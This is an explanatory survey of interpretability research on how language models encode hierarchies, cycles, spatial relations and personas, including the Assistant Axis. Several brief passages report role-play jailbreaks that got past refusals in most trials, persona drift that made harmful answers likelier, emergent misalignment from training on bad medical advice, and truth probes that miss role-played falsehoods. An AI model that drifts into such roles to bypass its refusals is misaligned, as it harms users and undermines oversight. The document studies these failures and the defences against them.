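Categories such as "mammal" don't have coordinates as places do, but researchers can still check how they relate to one another. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so if a model has a separate direction for each category, those directions should reflect the hierarchy. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out how the directions should be related and then looked for that relation.

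### "Animal" as a vector

Most probes use the activations a model produces as it processes text. Park and colleagues instead studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses to predict the next token. The model has one fixed unembedding vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. If the last layer produces the activation h, the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h · g(y)).

Suppose someone adds a vector v to h to make the model more likely to write about animals. The score of each token y then rises by v · g(y). If this increase were larger for "dog" than for "robin", v would also push the model towards mammals, so it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". A pure animal vector must therefore give the same v · g(y) for every animal word and a single lower value for all other words, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. The team then set the length of v so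 that v · g(y) for animal words equals the length squared.

In a toy model with two numbers per word, bird words are at (1, 1), mammal words are at (1, −1) and everything else is at (0, 0).

| Vector | Bird words | Mammal words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird = (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal = (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The steps from "animal" to "bird", (0, 1), and from "mammal" to "bird", (0, 2), are both at right angles to the animal vector. Park and colleagues proved that this must happen whenever such vectors exist, so the vector for a narrower category is always the broader category's vector plus a perpendicular vector. The members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid shape. The vectors for "animal" and "bird" overlap a good deal, which Park and colleagues expect to cause trouble for methods that look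 for a separate feature for each concept.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how you measure angles. The team first "whitened" the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the whole vocabulary has mean zero and varies equally in every direction. This doesn't change the model's predictions, as long as the activations get the matching inverse change.

The team used WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into increasingly general categories. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each category, they computed a direction much like the regularised discriminant from the average and scatter of the category's words, fitting it on 80% of the words and testing it on the rest. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, the held-out words averaged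 close to 1 and random words close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. The step from grandparent to parent category was also nearly perpendicular to the step from parent to child, as the theory predicts. Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

The method covers only single-token words and only the model's final layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) avoid both limits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They fit a linear map from a narrower concept's activation at an early layer to the broader concept's activation at a later layer. Their method can handle pairs such as Babe Ruth and "baseball player".

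### Would nonsense categories do as well?

The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and solid shapes would appear for almost any categories. In the post, the original code produced much the same plots for five made-up categories filled with unrelated words, and for unembedding vectors from an untrained model.

The post attributes this to whitening, which pushes vectors towards being perpendicular. In a model with only six tokens, a to f, and at least six dimensions, whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. We can then arbitrarily call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". With the length rule from above, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The step between them is (2a − b − c)/3, and its product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so this meaningless hierarchy passes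 the test perfectly.

Real language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But two random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

One of the original researchers replied in the comments on an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, conceding that the first experiments lacked baselines and describing new ones. When the team paired each category with a random parent, the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't produce them. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, because a child category's words are still a subset of its parent's. This is the "blegg" effect, and it confirms part of the criticism.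 The team then removed the effect of this overlap by fitting parent and child on separate samples of words. Real categories still gave right angles, but the shuffled vectors no longer did.

The critics had also claimed that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" came out perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. According to the reply, the critics never estimated a vector for joy in their plot. With that vector estimated, the cosine between the two was 0.22, so they were neither perpendicular nor opposite.

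So the evidence comes mainly from the split-sample test, since the original plots show little. Gemma's output vectors do reflect the hierarchy of meaning, but researchers need a careful control to separate this from the geometry that whitening and shared words produce.

### Days and months in circles

The days of the week pose the same problem as longitude, because on a straight line Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need several dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a few features from a large dictionary. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

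On an ideal circle, day k sits at the angle 2πk/7. Moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103° from any starting day, so the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions about which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. That may not hold for every model or task. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and others in which a Llama model had circular representations but did the sums in base ten.

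A linear probe can identify a single day even when the days of the week are arranged in a circle. A probe for Monday can use Monday's own position as its direction. Monday then scores 1 and the closest days, Sunday and Tuesday, score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days.

### How word counts produce circles and trees

The circles appear even in static word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues explain why. Their starting point is a table M with a row and a column for every word:

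Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the chance that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. The entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than their frequencies would suggest. Earlier work had shown that models such as Word2Vec in effect learn the main eigenvectors of the table M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps the same pattern when multiplied by M and is only rescaled. The scale factor is the eigenvalue, and a pattern with a larger eigenvalue accounts for more of the variation in the embedding.

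Take the four seasons, and suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.25 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.25 | nothing |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.75 | winter from summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.75 | spring from autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.25 | winter and summer from spring and autumn |

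The first pattern is the same for every season. The next two place the seasons around a circle in calendar order, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The calculation relies only on M depending on the distance between two seasons and not on which seasons they are, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry.

For any number of evenly spaced words on a loop, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. When M falls off exponentially with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and produce the circle, while faster waves add ripples. Years of history don't loop, so they form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up the waves, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise. Places require waves in two directions, which form a curved sheet. A probe can read approximate latitude and longitude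 from that sheet.

The proofs apply to word embeddings and assume exact symmetry, evenly spaced words and enough dimensions. For large language models, Karkada and colleagues only observed that the predicted shapes match the activations well. They also found that the months still formed a circle in word embeddings after they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, so that each month still appears with its own seasonal words. They proved that such a hidden common cause, here the time of year, makes the main patterns robust.

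Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same reasoning to categories. They find that M falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words, measured in steps through the WordNet tree. Suppose the only words are bird, fish, flower and tree, and M halves with each step. Bird and fish are two steps apart, through "animal", so their entry in M is 0.25. Bird and flower are four steps apart, so theirs is 0.0625. The pattern that separates the two animals from the two plants, (1, 1, −1, −1), has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.0625 = 1.125. The pattern that separates bird from fish, (1, −1, 0, 0), has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Broad divisions therefore have larger eigenvalues than fine ones, and Nava and Wyart proved that this ordering holds for any symmetrical binary tree in which M is positive and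 falls with distance.

They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many root words. Both the word embeddings and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the predicted patterns much better than a shuffled version did. They also built artificial embeddings from the fitted exponential curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' right-angle test on them. The angles were close to 90°, as in Gemma, but not exactly 90°.

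Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do when added to an activation. Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry may be useful but doesn't arise for that reason. Their case is strong for word embedding models, which learn only from co-occurrence. They show that word counts are enough to produce the pattern in Gemma, but this doesn't exclude other causes.

### A ring or seven separate points?

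When the seven days lie on a circle, the points between them may also mean something. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent the midnight between them, or uncertainty about which day it is. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position towards the previous day, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation of the day's name along the curve in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later activations and output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An earlier study that found smooth changes had also intervened at a late layer.

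The experiments on time of day are stronger evidence against a continuous ring. Across 22 clock times in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the day's activation moved at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The team then gave the model prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activation halfway to Thursday's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely in directions outside the ring.

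Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two days and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the odds were even. In ordinary web text, the days looked widely scattered because the context mostly shifted all seven together. When the team swapped each of the seven names into the same passages and subtracted the average for each passage, seven tight clusters appeared.

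Days of the week are a hard case for continuity because they are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave colours and other continuous concepts for later work, and they note that the staircase comes partly from the model's scores for the day names. But a smooth curve through a few averages is evidence only about those averages.

### Objects in a described scene

Word counts can explain why "mug" is near "cup" in an embedding, but the model has to get the mug's position in "The mug is above the lamp" from the sentence itself. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such positions in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They combined 61 household nouns with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) in sentences of this form, keeping a tenth of the nouns for testing. They read the activation at the last token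 before the full stop.

Linear probes for the relation were right 100% of the time at layers 8, 16 and 24. This score is easy to reach because the sentence names the relation. A probe needs only some trace of the word "above" at the end of the sentence, and a probe on the average of the sentence's static word vectors would probably do nearly as well.

The geometric checks are stricter. In a real map of space, "left" should point opposite to "right", and "above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues measured both properties, first with the full vectors and then with only the main directions along which the vectors differ. The first three rows of the table give the angle between one vector and the reverse of its opposite, and the last row gives the average angle between a diagonal and the sum of its parts. In a perfect map, all of these angles would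 be 0°.

| Check at layer 24 | Full vectors | Main directions only |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |
| Diagonals, such as above and right | 67° | 6° |

Only left and right are close to opposites in the full vectors. The clearer pattern of opposites depends on the projection, which favours it. Any two vectors of equal length become exact opposites when projected onto the direction along which they differ. With six vectors and three directions, the projection doesn't force the correct words to pair up, so the result does support a three-dimensional space inside the model, but only weakly.

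Finally, the team added each relation's direction to the activation and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for above, below and left, in 79 for right, in 62 for in front and in only 5 for behind. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse. The successes show that these directions affect the answer, but not that the model moved the object in an internal scene, since a direction that only made the word "left" more likely would produce the same result.

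### When a linear probe finds nothing

Linear probes can at least detect circles and categories, but they can't detect some other arrangements. The simplest of these is the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Let x be 1 if a text mentions an animal and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the text is a question and 0 if not. Suppose the activation is just (x, y), and the concept is "an animal or a question, but not both".

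A linear probe gives each text the score w₁x + w₂y. The two kinds of text with the concept, (1, 0) and (0, 1), score w₁ and w₂. The two without it, (0, 0) and (1, 1), score 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs have the same average for any weights, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. If all four kinds are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. The activation still determines whether a text has the concept, because x + y − 2xy is 1 for every text with the concept and 0 for every text without it.

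A puzzle published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, contains a trained network with a similar blind spot. The network takes a vector for a short text and predicts eight properties, each with over 95% accuracy: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. At a hidden layer with 64 numbers, linear probes and small nonlinear probes both read seven of these with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, about chance, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.987.

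The network stores "country" on the same direction as "food", but food depends on the sign of a text's score along that direction, and country depends on the score's distance from zero. For example, if texts score −3, −1, 1 or 3, those with positive scores mention food, and those scoring −1 or 1 mention a country. A linear probe can only separate high scores from low ones, so it can't pick out the countries in the middle. Squaring the score does separate them, because it gives 1 for texts that mention a country and 9 for the rest. The square alone identified countries with an AUROC of 0.976. Food and countries were unrelated in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain why they share a direction.

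The network is tiny and was part of an exercise, so it doesn't show how often large language models store information this way. But it does show that a linear probe can score at chance on a property that the network later outputs almost perfectly. One solver produced the same effect deliberately by training a new network with a penalty whenever a linear probe could read "country". On that network, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.519 and a nonlinear probe had 0.974.

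## How are named people and assigned roles represented?

Researchers use the word "persona" for several things that a probe might detect: a person mentioned in a text, such as Charles Darwin; a role, as when a user tells the model to answer as Darwin; and the default assistant, the helpful character that a developer trains a chat model to play when nobody assigns it a role. A probe trained on conversations that open with "You are Charles Darwin" may have learned to detect the role, Darwin's name, or just any departure from the default assistant.

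### People mentioned in a text

Famous people make a poor test of what a model stores about a person. Probes can predict when historical figures died, but static word vectors did nearly as well. A model can also guess facts about an unknown person from the name alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with PersonaQA, a set of profiles of 72 fictional people. In the first version, each profile fits its name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. A language model that had never seen the profiles got the country right 36% of the time, but only 2% of the time after the team shuffled the profiles among the names.

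A model can still guess parts of a shuffled profile, because some foods and sports are more popular than others. PersonaQA-Fantasy prevents this by using entirely invented profiles. For example, Thexyx Wyryx lives in Lumina, eats Braiseroast and plays a sport called Prismcourt. A model can learn these facts only from the biographies and interviews that the team generated for further training, so ordinary word statistics cannot explain what a probe finds.

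For the probing test, the team invented a larger set of 200 people and trained Llama-3.1-8B on all of them. Each person had six attributes, with at most ten possible values for each. The team then gave the model the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name, and recorded the layer 15 activation at the last token. For each attribute, they fitted a logistic regression probe on 160 people and tested it on the other 40. The model had been trained on those 40 people but the probe had not, so the probe could succeed only if the model represented a given sport or drink similarly for everyone who likes it.

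| Attribute | Probe accuracy on 40 people | Model's own recall (share of tokens correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 20% |
| Favourite food | 38% | 91% |
| Favourite drink | 30% | 78% |
| Favourite music | 20% | 79% |
| Favourite sport | 25% | 97% |
| Favourite board game | 20% | 79% |

If all ten values were equally common, guessing would be right for 4 of the 40 people on average. The probes were right for between 7 and 15. The 15 for food is far more than luck would explain, but guessing would get 7 or more right about one time in ten, so the 7 for country is very weak evidence. The model itself could barely recall the countries. It recalled the sports almost perfectly, but the probe identified only a quarter of them.

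The probe may be at fault, since 160 examples are few for 4,096 dimensions. Or the model may not retrieve someone's favourite sport until a prompt asks for it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of invented biographies, examined this by probing at several positions in each biography. If a probe can read a person's employer right after the full name, the model has linked the employer to the name. If the probe succeeds only near the end of the biography, the model may be inferring the employer from the birthday and university it has just read. *Activation Oracles* (2025) offers another explanation. Models trained on PersonaQA recalled over 80% of the facts when the questions matched the training format, but their recall depended on that format, so the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

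The linear probe's scores are low, but they can't come from facts stored in the probe itself, because it was fitted to 160 people and has no information about the other 40. A more powerful reader can answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested methods in which a second language model describes the first one's activations in words. These methods scored zero on PersonaQA-Fantasy until the second model had learned the invented facts too. It then gave correct answers even for activations from a model that had never learned them.

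### Telling one role from another

A role is easier to detect, but the method of comparison matters. Researchers often compare two activations by the cosine of the angle between them (cosine similarity), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this measure detects the character a model is playing. They wrote 30 characters who differed in formality, expertise, emotion and field, and had three models play each of them in 15-turn conversations on five topics. They recorded the model's activation just before each reply.

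One method then used a linear probe to identify the character in held-out conversations. The other found the ten activations with the highest cosine similarity and checked which characters they belonged to. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the characters.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, whole activation | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
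| Cosine similarity, ten directions taken from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity, ten directions of greatest variation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Cosine similarity gives the most weight to whatever makes the activations differ most, and here that was not the character. Reducing the activations to their main directions of variation made the results slightly worse, while reducing them to the ten directions that the probe relied on recovered much of the loss. The problem was smaller when the task was to identify the sentiment of single sentences, where the probe's lead over cosine similarity was only 0.03 to 0.09, compared with about 0.2 for characters.

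The probe was trained on all 30 characters and all five topics, and the activation depends on everything said so far in a conversation, so the probe may have learned each character's vocabulary. The results show that low cosine similarity is poor evidence that a model fails to distinguish two roles, but they don't show how the model distinguishes them.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied how a small Llama model processes an assigned role. They told it to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student", so that only one word differed between prompts. They copied the output of one component from one run into the other. Copying the first multilayer perceptron's output at that word alone had nearly as much effect on the answers as copying it at every position. Copying the outputs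 of attention layers in the middle of the model also had a large effect. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a richer representation of the word and that the middle layers carry it to where the model chooses its answer.

### The Assistant Axis

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that many separate role vectors do not necessarily form a structured space of characters. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for such a space in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and for the default assistant's place in it.

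The researchers drew up 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts (instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each role produced 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses. A separate language model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly in character or not at all. For each role with enough usable responses, the team averaged the middle-layer activations over all the response tokens, separately for fully and partly in-character responses. Every role answered the same questions, so comparing two roles' averages largely cancels out the subject matter.

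This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. The team then computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' scores on it correlating above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme of this component, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine.

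The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

v = μ(assistant) − average of the role vectors

where μ(assistant) is the average activation when the model answers the same questions as itself, and the role vectors are those from fully in-character responses. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between v and the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend v for other models, because nothing guarantees that the first component will always separate the assistant from the rest.

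Moving activations along the axis changed how readily the models took on a role. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Pushes towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks in this test told the model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests, and they worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

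Constant steering also affects ordinary conversations, so the team tried a gentler method called activation capping. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces each activation h by

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If h · v is above the threshold τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the score to 5. Capping in a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks. The team chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated.

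Models also moved away from the assistant end without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept them close to it, while therapy-like talk and discussions of the model's own nature drew them away. The user's latest message predicted the position of the reply well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. A position far from the assistant end made harmful answers more likely but did not always produce them. In Qwen, the position on the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

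The origin of the axis is less certain. The team fed responses from the chat version of Gemma to its base version, which had no training as an assistant, and found nearly identical components. They infer that the axis already exists before assistant training. But both versions processed the same texts, and a bard's answers contain different words from a consultant's. The static-embedding comparison that Barenholtz proposes would measure how much of the axis comes from vocabulary. Steering gives better evidence. Pushing the base models towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist, and less often with religious callings.

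The assistant axis also differs between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Two independent English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The similarity to English was 0.91 for Spanish but 0.38 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with fewer web pages. Two Swahili versions had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, so noise explains only part of the difference from English. The model's default state fell below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, so a cap set in English would alter ordinary answers in them. But the choice of axis made little practical difference to steering. Pushing away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing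 along the English one.

Researchers have also used role vectors as coordinates for detecting deception and sycophancy, as in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

### What a role keeps from the assistant

Subtracting one average from another removes whatever they share, so the Assistant Axis can show how a role differs from the assistant but not what the role keeps from it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues addressed this in *Many Are My Names* (August 2026) by using features from sparse autoencoders.

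They compared three situations in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model. In the first, the model answered emotional messages as the assistant. In the second, it answered them as one of four characters: a janitor called Jamy, a teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote a story in which a character expressed an emotion. They collected features from layers 9, 17 and 22, at the tokens between the user's message and the reply and at the words "you" and "I". They removed features that were rare, equally active everywhere or dependent on the exact wording of the instruction, which left 108, 225 and 196 features respectively. To identify what each feature does, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe the change.

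Only eight, five and two of the features at the three layers made other speakers more like the assistant. Some added habits such as offering help, and others made a character refer to itself as an AI. The features for habits were active in 82% of the assistant's responses on average and in 57% of the role-play responses. One of these, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of responses for the assistant and all four characters. In stories, the features for habits were active at most 2.2% of the time. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the assistant instead of replacing it, whereas a character in a story does not have the assistant as its core.

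The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion. Many of the prompts for the assistant and the roles used the same user messages and differed only in the system prompt. The stories began with a different kind of request and had no distressed user to comfort. A feature for comforting the user would therefore be active for the assistant and the roles but inactive in the stories, whoever was speaking. Steering provides stronger evidence, because several of the features changed how the roles behaved but had no effect on story characters.

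Two features at layer 9 showed the opposite pattern. They were active in only 4% to 8% of the assistant's responses, but in most role-play responses and in every story that a user requested. Weakening them made the model comment on how it would play the character instead of playing it. Danilov and colleagues call the underlying state Immersive Simulation Mode. One of the features was active in only 45% of the responses as Jane, the character most similar to the assistant in style. It was also sometimes active when the model had no role to play, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of messages) or anger (16%). The team links this to the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

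### Does playing Darwin change what the model represents as true?

A role can affect a model's preferences as well as its style. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model would prefer while playing each of seven characters, including a contrarian and a slacker. A probe trained on one character predicted another's preferences better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would explain. The probes therefore seem to partly detect what the current character prefers.

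Truth might work the same way. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth, and a truth probe could rate that claim by Aristotle's beliefs or by modern knowledge. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), using Llama 3.3 70B, with a partial repeat on Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

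For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. All the characters also shared two sets of statements, one of obvious falsehoods and one of simple facts true in any era.

| Category | True today? | Would the character agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | no | yes |
| Era-false | no | no |
| Era-true | yes | yes |
| Era-disbelieved | yes | no |
| Modern-true | yes | could not know |
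| Modern-false | no | could not know |

The main comparison is between false statements that Darwin would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and era-false statements on similar topics, which he would also have rejected. If role-play changes only the model's words, the probe's scores for the two categories should change by the same amount.

The team trained a logistic probe on 800 true and 800 false statements with no role assigned, then applied it to the last token of each test statement. They measured the "protection gap", which is the change in the average era-believed score minus the change in the average era-false score. The next table gives the gap at layer 56 of Llama, in the probe's raw units.

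| Method | What the team did | Protection gap | Characters with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | put 32 biographical questions and answers before the statement, without naming the character | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| System prompt | described the character, era and limits of knowledge | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | trained the model on 300 answers in character | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
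| Open Character Training | trained it on a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's descriptions of itself | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

Every method therefore shifted the probe's scores in favour of what the character would have believed, but not by enough to make those beliefs look true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43, while era-true statements scored 0.86. The models did adopt their characters, giving the character's identity in 100% of answers with a system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning, though only 50% with in-context learning.

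The ranking in the table depends on the measurement. When the team refitted the probe to each trained model and used the 0-to-1 scale, the gap at the same layer was +0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for fine-tuning. Open Character Training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected, but only when measured with the refitted probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues then tested how firmly the models held the false beliefs. They had the models assert an era-believed claim and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The fine-tuned Llama models defended the claim 14% of the time and reasoned from it 34.5% of the time. They defended era-true statements 65% of the time, so they were not giving in to every challenge. With Open Character Training, the rates for era-believed claims rose to 62% and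 70%. The increase may reflect a deeper change in the model, or just better training in staying in character.

For comparison, the team trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama, this raised the scores of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28, over five times the rise from fine-tuning on a character. The two figures come from different kinds of statements, but emergent misalignment also produced the larger change in Llama in a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data.

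Some of the controls are less reassuring than the paper suggests. At layer 30 of Llama, biographical facts about the right character produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other characters and about 0.33 for neutral encyclopedia-style facts. Much of the effect of in-context learning could therefore come from any old-fashioned context, although in Qwen only the right character's facts produced a positive gap. Layer 30 is also a poor choice because the probe there did no better than chance on ordinary true and false statements in the experiment's chat format. At layer 56, the probe's AUROC was 0.92.

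The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Superseded theories were once serious science, and they scored well above the average false statement before any role-play. Comparing changes in score corrects for this advantage if it is constant, but not if it grows when the context is historical.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many existing truth probes don't flag the false things a model says when it plays a character such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe should still flag them if ordinary role-play leaves the truth signal mostly intact.

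## Which reading method works best across hundreds of concepts?

Most studies of places, objects and personas applied one or two methods to a handful of concepts, so their scores are little help in choosing a method. Several teams have since compared methods on many concepts at once. When labelled examples are available, the simplest probes have detected concepts about as well as any more complex method. The main alternative has been the sparse autoencoder, which is trained without labels.

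### How a sparse autoencoder becomes a detector

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

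‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both options rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training pushes towards the single feature. Researchers hope that activations sharing a feature also share a meaning. Some versions of the method drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

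Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. Because a dictionary can contain a million features, they usually have a language model read the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a short label.

The value of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ), which is the score of a linear probe with negative values set to zero. A supervised probe's weights are trained on labelled examples of one concept, but a feature's weights are trained to reconstruct activations, so there may be no feature that matches the concept a researcher wants.

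### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested twelve ways of detecting concepts and twelve ways of steering with them. It used activations from two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, were labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. Each concept therefore already had a feature meant to detect it, which should have favoured the sparse autoencoders.

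For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set of about 72 texts also included hard negatives, which use a related word in the wrong sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Each method scored every token, and the team combined these scores into one per text.

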